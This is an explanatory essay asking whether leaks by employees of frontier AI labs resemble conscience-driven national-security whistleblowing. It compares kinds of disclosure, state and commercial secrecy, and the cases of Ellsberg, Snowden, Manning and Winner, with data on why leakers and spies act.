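# Are AI lab leaks acts of conscience like national-security whistleblowing?

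## What separates a leak from whistleblowing, spying and resignation in protest?

Frontier AI labs are companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They keep much of their work secret, and some employees have broken that secrecy or protested against it. Employees have signed public warnings, resigned over safety, talked to reporters and, in some cases, taken files. The obvious comparison is with people who disclosed state secrets, above all Daniel Ellsberg, the defence contractor who gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War, and Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency contractor whose disclosures became public in 2013. Anyone who draws this comparison suggests that the AI insiders acted from conscience, meaning that they spoke mainly because they thought silence would be wrong.

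The word "leak" makes this hard to judge because in everyday use it covers very different acts, which may have nothing in common except that they anger an employer. In 2024 current and former OpenAI employees wrote an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. Such a letter need not contain any secrets, whereas a tip to a reporter usually does. The word is also used for the theft of files. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026).

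### Six kinds of disclosure

To leak is to pass confidential information to an outsider without permission, whatever the motive. Ellsberg's release of the Pentagon Papers is the textbook case. The law professor Pozen (2013) notes in *The Leaky Leviathan* that scholars have not settled on one definition. Pozen's working definition is narrower and covers only government insiders who, outside any formal process, give the media information that law, policy or convention keeps confidential, and who expect to stay anonymous. It would exclude a signed memoir full of secrets, because the source is known. The broader definition does not specify who receives the material or whether the source is named, and both facts matter for judging motive.

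Whistleblowing is disclosure by a current or former member of an organisation of practices they think illegal, immoral or illegitimate, to someone who may be able to act. This closely follows the definition in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management scholars Near and Miceli, which is still the one researchers use most. Whistleblowers need someone else to act because they lack the authority to stop the practice themselves. Some blow the whistle as part of their job. Near and Miceli mention a Defense Department auditor who reported overcharging for aircraft parts and said that his superiors then transferred him against his will. They write that whether a practice is illegitimate lies "in the eye of the beholder", so a whistleblower can be sincere and mistaken. Whistleblowing also doesn't have to be a leak, because an employee who reports to an official with the authority to hear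 the matter has broken no confidence.

Near and Miceli define whistleblowing without reference to the person's motive for speaking. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a rival definition that includes motive, "the voluntary release of non-public information, as a moral protest". Adopting that definition would settle the present question by wording alone, because it makes every whistleblower conscientious. Motive still enters Near and Miceli's account, since they distinguish whistleblowing from theft and embezzlement because thieves and embezzlers intend to harm the organisation.

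Espionage in the traditional sense is disclosure to a foreign power or its agents. A spy and a newspaper's source might copy the same document, but they give it to different recipients. The main American statute, the Espionage Act of 1917, blurs this distinction because it also covers people who give secrets to the press. The clearest example of espionage in the AI industry is Ding, whom the jury found guilty on seven counts of economic espionage for taking trade secrets to benefit the Chinese government.

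Trade-secret theft does not require a foreign government's involvement. The jury also convicted Ding on seven counts of it. Another example would be an engineer who joined a rival and brought the old employer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who has them run it.

Resignation in protest is different again. Near and Miceli borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice", which is complaint, and "exit", which is leaving. A public resignation combines the two. A researcher who quits over safety and writes that the company neglects the risks of AI may have given the public an opinion without revealing anything confidential. The statement is a leak only if it includes confidential details.

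Some apparent leaks have official approval. Pozen calls these "plants". *The Leaky Leviathan* describes news stories about the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen, a programme whose existence was classified. Unnamed American officials told reporters what the programme was for and said that the Yemeni government had consented. If the White House approved those conversations, as Pozen supposes for the sake of argument, it got its account into print without having to acknowledge the strikes. William Daley, once President Obama's chief of staff, said he was "all for leaking when it's organized". A plant is not strictly a leak, because it is authorised, but readers usually cannot tell the difference. Pozen thinks much of what reaches the press falls somewhere between full permission and none.

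### State secrecy and commercial secrecy

Classification is the state's legal system for marking information secret and punishing its unauthorised release. In the United States the rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) still cites as the source of the three levels of secrecy. The power to classify belongs to the president, the vice-president, agency heads and officials who have received it by designation or written delegation. Whoever uses it must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence methods or weapons of mass destruction. The expected damage to national security sets the level:

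- Confidential, for damage;
- Secret, for serious damage;
- Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage.

To see classified material, a person needs a security clearance (an official finding that they are eligible), a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular information. Even so, about 4.2 million people were eligible for access in 2019, including 1.3 million at the Top Secret level, according to official figures in ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022).

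The order also limits secrecy. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment, and nothing may stay classified indefinitely. The order directs people with access to challenge any classification they believe in good faith to be improper, and agencies to protect them from retribution when they do. But Pozen notes that no court has ever accepted improper classification as a defence, so these limits do little to protect someone who has already gone to the press.

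Commercial secrecy has no such rulebook. Companies rely on contracts, trade-secret law, limits on who can see what, and the threat of dismissal. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group LawAI, explains the main elements. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract not to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise the company, and it can forbid even criticism based entirely on public facts. A trade secret is business information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Wrongfully disclosing one can lead to a lawsuit or criminal charges.

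Companies can also use pay to enforce silence. In 2024 it came out that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements and giving up their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. LawAI reads the terms as ones that would have barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the provisions from future contracts.

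Government classification and commercial secrecy have different stated purposes. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information merely because it is embarrassing, while preventing embarrassment is more or less the purpose of a non-disparagement clause. But commercial secrecy can also protect the public. LawAI points out that a developer has less reason to invest in research if rivals can promptly copy the results, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help hostile governments or criminals reproduce it. The same contract may therefore require an insider at an AI lab to keep some secrets that protect the public and others that protect the firm's reputation.

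### Reading motive from the outside

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so outsiders must infer it from what the discloser did and from the accounts of the discloser and the employer, both of whom have something to protect. Near and Miceli open with a disgruntled employee who tells the press that managers refuse to fix flaws in a nuclear plant. One listener attributes the complaint to resentment, another dismisses it as a technicality, and a third wants a prosecution, but the employee could be bitter and still be right about the plant.

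Motives are usually mixed as well. In 1984 Stephen Hess, who studied relations between government and the press, sorted leaks by purpose in a list that Pozen repeats. People leak to feel important, to win a reporter's goodwill, to help or hurt a policy, to settle a grudge, to see who objects to an idea, or to reveal an abuse. One leak can serve several of these purposes, and Pozen adds that the leaker may be unaware of some of them. Requiring pure conscience would disqualify nearly everyone, so the workable standard for a conscience-driven disclosure is that the leaker acted mainly from a belief that silence would be wrong.

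Six facts about a case offer indirect evidence of that reason.

What a person stood to lose is only weak evidence of whether they acted from conscience. Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested tens of millions of Facebook profiles, risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements (Katyal, 2019, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Someone who knowingly accepts a heavy loss probably has a strong reason, but it need not be conscience. Spies and people bent on revenge also run enormous risks, and some disclosers simply expect not to get caught. A small potential loss is also little evidence of insincerity. Near and Miceli expect people with another job to go to, or a supportive family, to be readier to speak, and such people may be just as sincere even though they face less danger.

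Sometimes what a person stood to gain fully explains the act, without any role for conscience. Ding took the documents to build a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). But a benefit that arrives afterwards, such as a book contract or a better job, may have played no part in the decision. Even a reward known in advance is weak evidence of greed, because a few federal statutes deliberately pay whistleblowers for valuable information. Financial records also can't show whether someone acted out of ego or a grudge.

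Knowing who received the information considerably narrows what kind of act it was. A regulator can act on evidence of wrongdoing, while a competitor or a foreign intelligence service can mostly just exploit it. Leaking to a reporter is ambiguous, because any motive on Hess's list can lead someone to do it.

Going first to a manager, an ombudsman or an official overseer suggests that the person wanted to stop the practice more than to cause a scandal. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* finds that the great majority of employees do tell someone inside first, and that outside disclosure tends to follow when the organisation has punished or discouraged such reports. The motives of people who skip internal channels are much harder to judge, because indifference and distrust lead to the same behaviour. The secrecy expert Steven Aftergood told Pozen that most people who leak classified information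 either have no interest in the official channels or do not trust them to be safe and effective. Distrust is also a good reason to stay silent, because people want to know that speaking up will work. When the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees around 1981, about 80% put effectiveness among the two most important motivating factors, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. Many employees who stay silent may therefore object to a practice but doubt that reporting it would help.

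People who disclose information under their own names can be questioned about grudges and money, which makes the other evidence easier to check. They also have more to lose, though being named can bring fame. Near and Miceli observe that anonymity can affect how far people believe a complaint, but they still count anonymous sources as whistleblowers, including Deep Throat, the source in the Watergate scandal. Both a frightened, conscientious person and a schemer would choose anonymity.

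What the person held back may be the most telling of the six. Someone who releases proof of an abuse but withholds the names of agents, or instructions for making a weapon, has apparently thought about who might get hurt. However, it can be hard to establish who withheld the details. News organisations have often cut sensitive details after officials warned them of the danger, so a careful article does not prove that the source was careful. A source may also have lacked access to the missing material, or left it out because it weakened the case.

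### Motive, content and justification

Arguments about leaks often confuse three questions: whether the person acted from conscience, whether the information served the public, and whether the act was justified. Answering one does not settle the others. The resentful employee at the nuclear plant could save lives, and a completely sincere researcher could misread a test result or publish something that helps a terrorist.

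Even the value of the disclosed information may be mixed. *Outlawing Leaks*, an essay on how a new American statute might treat leaks, observes that a disclosure of national security information can both damage the country and be indispensable to democracy, and it asks how much intent should matter. LawAI explains that Illinois law protects an employee who has a "good faith belief" that the disclosed information concerns a substantial and specific danger to health or safety, though a person can honestly hold that belief and still report the danger out of spite.

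Whether a disclosure is justified depends on motive and content, but also on whether a less harmful route was open, how much the person released and what they had promised. Philosophers have proposed criteria for weighing these factors. A recent dispute at OpenAI raises similar questions. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company parted with three safety researchers who, it said, had violated its protocols for sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the three had accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and that the company spoke of a "breach of trust". Both complaints could be accurate, since one concerns how the researchers handled information and the other how the company ranks safety, but neither would establish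 why the three acted as they did.

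## What moved Ellsberg, Snowden and others who disclosed state secrets?

Daniel Ellsberg worked on the Vietnam War for years before he tried to end it. He had been a Marine and a Defense Department official, and had spent two years in Vietnam studying counter-insurgency for the State Department. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who was losing faith in the war, commissioned a secret history of how the United States had got into it. Ellsberg drafted 350 pages on President Kennedy's decisions of 1961. The finished study filled 47 volumes and 7,000 pages, according to the chronology in LSU Law Center's *The Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers) Trial*. In 1969 Ellsberg obtained a full set at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with government contracts, and became one of very few people to read it all.

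### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Ellsberg told the *Boston Globe* in March 1971 that he had begun the study believing the war was a reasonable effort that turned out to be a mistake. The documents convinced him that the officials who escalated it had known they were taking desperate gambles. "I'd been lied to. The whole country had been lied to," he told Democracy Now! fifty years later. By 1969 he believed that the new president, Richard Nixon, was about to repeat the history Ellsberg had been reading.

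Ellsberg did not act on this knowledge at once. In *A Change of Heart*, he traces his decision to a pacifist conference at Haverford College in August 1969, where a draft resister named Randy Kehler said he would soon join his friends in jail and could look forward to it without fear. Ellsberg came away asking what he could do to help end the war now that he too was ready to go to prison. He had already risked his life many times on the roads of Vietnam, so he took for granted that he could face prison.

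The next month Ellsberg told Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague, that the study revealed a lot of high-level lying. Russo replied that he ought to make it public. A week later, as Ellsberg recalls in *Nuclear Hero’s “Crime” Was Making Us Safer*, he phoned Russo and asked for help. On 1 October they began copying the volumes at an advertising agency that Russo's girlfriend ran.

Ellsberg tried Congress before he went to the newspapers. From November 1969 he gave the Pentagon Papers to William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, hoping for public hearings. In *Daniel Ellsberg's Efforts to Release the Pentagon Papers to Congress*, Ellsberg says that Fulbright asked the Defense Department for an official copy several times and never got one, and that Fulbright's aide worried that releasing the leaked copy would cost the whole Senate its access to classified material.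 By December 1970 Fulbright was asking, "Isn't it after all only history?" Senator George McGovern, who was running for president, agreed to read the papers aloud in the Senate but changed his mind a week later. A Republican senator, Charles Mathias, wanted something on Nixon instead, so Ellsberg gave him a classified study from Nixon's own National Security Council. Ellsberg had also urged Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief foreign-policy adviser, to read the papers.

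Ellsberg had a practical reason to prefer Congress, since he thought a prominent senator's support might deter a prosecution or shorten his sentence. But he says he cared more about getting hearings, and he told each senator he was prepared to go to prison. When his wife, Patricia, asked how he could be sure he was right and the senators wrong, he said he couldn't be. He had to rely on his own judgement because the senators had not read the documents.

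In March 1971 Ellsberg approached Neil Sheehan, a *New York Times* reporter he knew from Vietnam. Ellsberg writes in *Daniel Ellsberg’s Relations with Neil Sheehan* that he let Sheehan read the papers and take notes but not make a copy. He feared that if a copy sat at the *Times* before the editors had committed to publishing at length, someone would tip off the FBI and agents would seize his other sets. Sheehan waited until the Ellsbergs were away and copied everything anyway. He admitted this to his editors, according to a 1971 legal memo obtained by The Intercept (2023). In April Ellsberg agreed to hand over a copy, unaware that the paper already had one. On 12 June he learned by chance from a *Times* editor that the story was about to run.

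On 15 June the government won a temporary order stopping the *Times* from publishing more of the study. Ellsberg then gave copies to the *Washington Post* and, as courts stopped more papers, to others, until nineteen had published parts of it. He and Patricia spent thirteen days moving between motels and borrowed apartments while the FBI looked for them. After a warrant was issued for his arrest, he stayed hidden for two more days because he still had copies to distribute, as he recounts in *Going Underground*. On 28 June he surrendered in Boston and told the crowd that as a responsible citizen he could no longer help conceal the information. Partly to clear former colleagues of suspicion, he said he had acted solely on his own initiative. Two days later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers.

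Ellsberg faced twelve felony counts and a possible 115 years in prison. His trial opened in January 1973 and collapsed in May, after revelations about how the White House had pursued him. A special unit had burgled his psychiatrist's office in search of damaging material. The FBI had overheard him on a wiretap of a former colleague's phone, and the logs had vanished from its files, as Time's *Pentagon Papers* reported. Nixon's staff had invited the judge, Matthew Byrne, to discuss becoming director of the FBI during the trial, according to The Harvard Crimson. Byrne dismissed all the charges because of the government's conduct, so no jury decided whether Ellsberg had committed a crime. In the ruling, which Famous Trials reproduces, Byrne wrote that he would have preferred to see the legal issues "litigated to completion".

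The leak did not quickly end the war, which lasted until 1975. In *Pentagon Papers*, Ellsberg claims that it helped indirectly. He says Nixon feared that Ellsberg held more secrets, from Nixon's own administration, and ordered crimes to silence him. Those crimes later figured in the impeachment proceedings, and in the same political climate Congress cut off money for combat in 1973. Ellsberg is judging the effect of his own leak, and Congress had other reasons to stop funding the war, but the burglary of his psychiatrist's office certainly followed from the leak.

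Nixon privately called the disclosure "criminally traitorous", and his aides set out to portray Ellsberg as unstable. *Newsweek* described him as "almost a compulsive" talker whose insistence on the documents came close to obsession. A hostile reader can also find vanity in Ellsberg's memoir, where he concedes that he told the journalist I. F. Stone about the papers partly to win Stone's respect. But he turned down an interview for a *Time* cover story because a friend advised him that it would look like publicity-seeking and shift attention from the war. He also felt guilty about his own part in the war, and told one senator he was sorry that he had missed chances to stop it while he was at the Pentagon. Such remorse is hard to separate from conscience. The memoir appeared three decades later, but one of its central claims has support from the time. In June 1971, before Ellsberg surrendered,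 McGovern's aide told *Newsweek* that Ellsberg had vowed to publish even if he went to jail.

### Snowden and the National Security Agency

Edward Snowden was a computer technician, without Ellsberg's rank or access to senators. He joined the CIA in 2006 and from 2009 worked for contractors at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. In July 2012, at an NSA site in Hawaii, he began downloading classified files in bulk. That December he wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald under the name "Cincinnatus", and in January he contacted the film-maker Laura Poitras. In March 2013 he took a job with the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton that gave him access to more documents. In May he told his supervisor he needed treatment for epilepsy, then flew to Hong Kong.

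Greenwald's first story, about the NSA's collection of Americans' telephone records, appeared in the *Guardian* on 5 June. Four days later Snowden identified himself as the source. In a filmed interview he said he did not want to live in a society that did "these sorts of things". He later described a "breaking point" in March 2013, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the NSA was not collecting information about large numbers of Americans. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that this testimony was inaccurate.

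Snowden chose his journalists carefully. Besides Greenwald and Poitras, he gave archives of documents to Ewen MacAskill of the *Guardian* and Barton Gellman, who wrote for the *Washington Post*. Snowden said he had avoided the *New York Times* because it had held back a story about warrantless wiretapping for a year. He let the reporters decide what to publish.

On 23 June Snowden flew to Moscow. He had a seat on a flight to Havana the next day but did not board it. Russia granted him asylum that August and citizenship in 2022. American prosecutors charged him with espionage and theft. Critics say he fled to Russia, but Gellman, writing for The Century Foundation, says that Snowden was trying to reach Ecuador and that Washington stranded him by revoking his passport.

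It is still disputed whether Snowden first complained inside the NSA. In 2014 he told the European Parliament that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials. The only written exchange to emerge began in April 2013, when he emailed the NSA's lawyers to ask whether a training course was right to rank executive orders equally with statutes. A lawyer explained that statutes prevail, and Snowden did not write back. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) found no evidence that he had voiced legal or moral objections to any official. Spoken remarks would leave no such evidence, and the review mentions a co-worker at an earlier posting who recalled Snowden saying that the government had overreached on surveillance. He may well have grumbled to colleagues, but nothing in writing supports his claim that he reported his concerns to officials.

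The committee argued that Snowden could have safely brought his concerns to it, because a 1998 law let contractors complain to the congressional intelligence committees and a Defense Department regulation forbade reprisals. But it acknowledged that the law does not explicitly prohibit reprisals. The Knight First Amendment Institute makes a stronger objection, that such channels suit isolated abuses but work badly when the complaint is about an official policy or a failure of the overseers themselves. Snowden's main complaint was of that kind. He objected to the collection of phone records, which a secret court had approved and the intelligence committees knew about.

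### The case against Snowden and the replies

The committee unanimously adopted its review after a two-year inquiry. Its case that Snowden acted out of grievance rests mainly on timing. In June 2012 he installed a software patch that crashed several servers. When an NSA manager sent a sarcastic email, he replied to everyone, copied in a senior executive and was reprimanded. He began the mass downloading about three weeks later, eight months before the Clapper testimony that he called his breaking point. He had also written to Greenwald and Poitras before that testimony.

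The House Intelligence Committee found a pattern of resentment and self-importance in Snowden. CIA managers had counselled him six times in about six months. According to the committee's review, he passed an NSA employment test in 2012 with answers from the files he had taken, then thought the job he won should pay nearly $120,000 instead of about $70,000. He searched for files on promotions in the personal network drives of people involved in a hiring decision about him. He also got colleagues to give him their security credentials, and one of them lost his clearance and resigned. The committee says in its published highlights that most of what he removed had nothing to do with privacy or civil liberties, and that he has had contact with Russian intelligence since reaching Moscow.

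Gellman, who discloses his own interest as a recipient of the documents, calls the committee's summary dishonest. The committee accused Snowden of lying about a high-school equivalency diploma, but Gellman gives the certificate's date and number. It also accused Snowden of inventing broken legs to explain why he left the Army, but Gellman found a diagnosis of stress fractures in both shins. Gellman disputes the committee's figure of 1.5 million stolen documents because senior intelligence officials had said they could only count what Snowden touched or assume he took everything he could reach. He concedes that Snowden's epilepsy story was a lie to cover his departure.

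These replies weaken the committee's portrayal of Snowden as a habitual liar, but they do much less to undermine its timeline. The review's evidence for the timeline has a separate weakness, because its staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers. To avoid jeopardizing a possible prosecution, they relied on officials who had read reports of interviews conducted by others. The co-workers' accounts also conflict. One remembered Snowden objecting to surveillance before he moved to Hawaii, while another said Snowden had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work.

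Resentment may explain why Snowden started when he did, but it doesn't explain the next eleven months well. In that time he sought out journalists who wrote about surveillance, gave them evidence of it, and left his home and career behind. If he had only wanted revenge on a manager, there were easier ways to get it. His search through the hiring files is harder to explain as an act of conscience, and Gellman's reply, written when only the summary was public, does not address it.

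In *Edward Snowden's Misplaced Idealism*, the columnist Ignatius (2013) accepted that Snowden might be sincere but attacked his judgement. Ignatius argued that Congress had already reformed surveillance after the excesses that followed the September 11 attacks, and that Snowden had single-handedly exposed lawful, supervised programmes. But in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised one of these programmes, the bulk collection of telephone records. A month later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. In 2020 another appeals court found the programme illegal and suggested that it might have been unconstitutional.

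The disclosures also led the Justice Department to start telling criminal defendants when evidence against them came from this kind of surveillance, and technology companies to encrypt the links between their data centres. The committee put the cost to the government at hundreds of millions of dollars and expected it to reach billions. Ignatius was right about some of the other programmes, which Congress kept. Fortune (2016) reported that the *Washington Post*, whose newsroom had published the documents, defended Snowden's prosecution in an editorial that year. The rulings vindicate one of his disclosures, but they are not evidence of why he made it.

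### Manning and Winner

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables in 2010. She told her court-martial that she had hoped to start a public debate about the wars and American foreign policy, and had approached the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* first. At sentencing, her lawyers stressed her isolation in the unit and her distress over her gender, and she apologised for hurting people. Her distress may have affected her judgement without being her reason for leaking. The judge sentenced her to 35 years, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017, after about seven years in custody.

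Reality Winner, an Air Force veteran who worked for an NSA contractor, sent one classified report to The Intercept in 2017. It described Russian attempts to hack a supplier of American election software and local election officials. She told FBI agents she could not see why the information was not already public when people had been arguing about it for so long. That explanation fits her choice of a single report, on a question the whole country was debating, better than the prosecutors' account does. They quoted private messages in which she said she hated America. She pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years and three months.

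### The "good" Ellsberg and the "bad" Snowden

Many commentators accept Ellsberg as a man of conscience and use him to condemn Snowden. After Ellsberg's death in 2023, the columnist David Brooks said on television that Ellsberg had leaked the right way, because he approached senators first and expected to spend his life in jail. Brooks argued that such conduct proves a leaker has a legitimate cause and is not just an egomaniac. Jonathan Capehart, appearing with him, stressed that Ellsberg stayed in the country and turned himself in. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which Ellsberg co-founded, quotes both men to rebut them.

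Malcolm Gladwell had drawn a similar contrast in the *New Yorker*. He imagined an ideal leaker, a highly qualified analyst who finds one troubling court order, consults a senator and gives only that order to a newspaper. He grouped this figure with Ellsberg and called Snowden a "radicalized hacker". EFF, a digital-rights group, responded with the case of Mark Klein, an AT&T technician it had represented in 2006. Klein had documents showing that the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. EFF took his evidence to several senators' offices but never got a meeting with a senator, and Congress never held a hearing on it. Klein's case shows that approaching senators can fail, and Ellsberg's own approaches to them also achieved little.

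Ellsberg himself rejected the contrast with Snowden. According to Statewatch's *Daniel Ellsberg on Edward Snowden*, he wrote in June 2013 that no leak in American history had been more important than Snowden's, including his own. He argued in the *Washington Post* that Snowden was right to leave the country, and in one of his last interviews he advised whistleblowers not to go through official channels, saying that this only marks them as troublemakers. He was not neutral, since he had welcomed Snowden onto the foundation's board, but he knew why he had stayed himself. He wanted to publicise the papers and could do so because he was free on bail.

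The foundation's claim that people facing similar charges now wait for trial in jail is too sweeping. A court refused Winner bail, but the NSA official Thomas Drake remained free before his trial date. When Secretary of State John Kerry urged Snowden in 2014 to come home and trust the legal system, Ellsberg said Snowden had "no chance" of a fair trial, as The Hill's *Pentagon Papers leaker* reported. A court would not have let Snowden argue that he acted in the public interest. Ellsberg's case offers little reassurance, since he went free only because the government had broken the law, a point the Los Angeles Times' *Ellsberg and Snowden* (2014) made against Kerry.

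Brooks still has a point, because strangers can more easily believe that leakers are sincere if they try other routes and accept punishment. That does not oblige them to do either, and leaving the country is just as consistent with conscience as with guilt. Ellsberg was also less open than the popular story suggests. He hid from the FBI, delayed surrendering on an arrest warrant until he had given away his last copies, and would not publicly confirm that he was the source until the day he surrendered.

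### Scoring the two cases

Ellsberg clearly leaked out of conscience, and Snowden probably did too. The table shows how strongly each sign supports a conscientious motive, leaving aside what each man held back.

| Sign of motive | Ellsberg | Snowden |
|---|---|---|
| What he stood to lose | Weak | Weak |
| What he stood to gain | Moderate | Moderate |
| Who received the material | Strong | Moderate |
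| Whether he tried internal channels first | Strong | None |
| Whether he used his own name | Moderate | Strong |

Both men risked decades in prison, which on its own is weak evidence, and Snowden took steps to escape the risk.

Neither Ellsberg nor Snowden seems to have acted for money, and the committee did not allege in its unclassified findings that anyone paid Snowden. Both became famous, and Snowden had quarreled with his managers, so he might have wanted revenge. But a desire for fame or revenge does not explain well what they chose to disclose.

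Ellsberg offered his documents first to legislators who could hold hearings on the war, and then to newspapers. Snowden went straight to journalists, a more ambiguous choice. His years in Russia also raise a doubt that Ellsberg's case does not. A Russian legislator said in 2016 that Snowden had shared intelligence with Moscow, while Snowden insists he has not shared the full cache with anyone.

Ellsberg and Snowden differ most in their use of internal channels. Ellsberg spent well over a year taking his case to Kissinger and to Fulbright and other members of Congress, although he admitted that even giving the papers to Fulbright broke the secrecy rules. Snowden said he had warned officials, but no documents support his claim. He had some reason to distrust the internal channels, but that doesn't count as having tried them.

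Snowden was more open than Ellsberg about being the source, though the two are usually contrasted the other way. He named himself within days of the first story, before prosecutors had charged him, while Ellsberg waited until the government had a warrant for his arrest.

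## How often are breaches of state secrecy matters of conscience?

Nobody knows what share of leaks of state secrets comes from conscience, but it is probably small. Ellsberg and Snowden are famous partly because they were unusual. Most people who pass secrets to reporters never face a charge, and the public never learns their names. Most Americans convicted of spying and related offences wanted money or put another country or cause first.

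### The everyday leak

Pozen repeats Stephen Hess's list of six types of leak, classified by motive: ego, goodwill, policy, animus (to settle a grudge), trial balloon (to test reactions to an idea) and whistleblower. Hess guessed that ego was the most common motive. Former officials and scholars give more weight to policy leaks, and Pozen adds that some leaks happen through carelessness. Only the whistleblower leak is by definition a response to wrongdoing, and it is the only type Hess associated mainly with career staff. But conscience can also motivate a policy leak. An official who reveals a planned air strike because it would kill civilians wants to change a policy and may also feel unable to keep quiet.

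In the mid-1980s, researchers at Harvard's Kennedy School asked hundreds of current and former senior officials about leaking. About half replied, and 42% of those said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press. The researchers suspected the true figure was higher. The officials' most common reasons were to correct false or misleading information, draw attention to an issue and build support. Correcting a falsehood can be a matter of conscience, but the other two reasons are ordinary politics. The survey didn't ask about classified information in particular.

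Classified leaks are common too. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee counted 147 in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986. Yet from the passage of the Espionage Act in 1917 to 2013, the government prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the media, eight of them under President Obama. Pozen estimates that even among the leaks officials reported or documented, fewer than 0.3% led to an indictment.

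The usual explanation for why so few leakers are prosecuted is that they are hard to catch and that a trial would expose more secrets. Pozen argues that officials also tolerate leaks because leaking serves them. Presidents rely on "plants", the authorised disclosures that aides make anonymously, and a steady flow of unauthorised leaks helps hide where these come from. If prosecutors charged a dozen leakers every year, unauthorised sources would fall silent, and readers would conclude that any anonymous story still appearing came from the White House. The president could no longer float an idea or send a foreign government a message and then deny having done so, and reporters who printed such stories would look like mouthpieces. Pozen thinks tolerance also placates Congress and the press, and makes up for the government classifying too much.

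Pozen's best evidence is that agencies seldom use penalties that need no trial, such as suspension or dismissal, even though these would expose nothing in court. Government auditors reviewed 68 leak investigations that the Defense Department conducted between 1975 and 1982 and found no sign that it had removed anyone from a position of trust.

The political scientist Sagar (2013) replied that legal and technological limits are easy to underestimate, and that strong public feeling about secrecy also restrains elected leaders. The rise in prosecutions under Obama lends this some support, because investigators had by then become much better at tracing leakers through email, phone and computer records. The two explanations are compatible, since an administration may be unable to catch most leakers and also not very eager to try. On either account, the typical leaker is more likely to be a well-placed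 official pursuing an advantage than a dissident. Reporters and officials have long said that most leaks come from the top, where people know both the secrets and the journalists.

### The people whom courts convicted

The fullest count of motives, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 Americans who were caught. Herbig did the study for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon body that looks at why trusted employees betray secrets. Most of the 209 were traditional spies, but the group also includes leakers, unregistered foreign agents, people who broke export controls and thieves of trade secrets. Coders used published sources to assign each person one main motive. The table groups people by when they began.

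| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209. Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause ahead of the United States, came second with 52. Disgruntlement, meaning resentment that usually began at work, accounted for 27. Ego, or the desire for recognition, was almost never the main motive, but it has become a common secondary one. When Herbig counted every motive, it made up 2% of the total for the earliest group and 13% for the latest.

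Conscience is not one of these categories. "Divided loyalties" includes both a convinced Communist and someone helping the country of their birth, and an official who thought a programme illegal has no obvious place. Herbig acknowledges that the coding was also a matter of judgement. She preferred evidence from the time of the crime, because spies tend to make their motives sound better once caught, but for some people she had only the later explanation.

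Only seven of the 209 were leakers. Herbig treats leaking as a form of espionage that differs from the classic kind mostly in that the first recipient is usually an American. She describes three recurring motives among the seven. Five strongly objected to something they had seen at work, five enjoyed being treated as experts, and three wanted to help people they sympathised with or had befriended. The groups overlap, and three of the five who objected to something at work also enjoyed being treated as experts.

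Matthew Diaz has perhaps the best claim to have acted from conscience. He was a Navy lawyer who arrived at the Guantánamo Bay detention centre in 2004, just after the Supreme Court ruled that the detainees could challenge their imprisonment. The Pentagon still refused to tell outside lawyers who the detainees were, which Diaz thought was illegal. At the end of his tour he printed a list of 551 names, hid it in a valentine and posted it to a lawyer who was suing for the names. He sent it anonymously, and at his sentencing he said he was ashamed of not having had the courage of his convictions.

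Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI linguist, also has a good claim to have acted from conscience. He gave a blogger transcripts of wiretaps on the Israeli embassy because he feared that Israel would attack Iran. Chelsea Manning objected to the conduct of two wars, though Herbig thinks the size and lack of focus of her leak also show ego and a young soldier's poor judgement.

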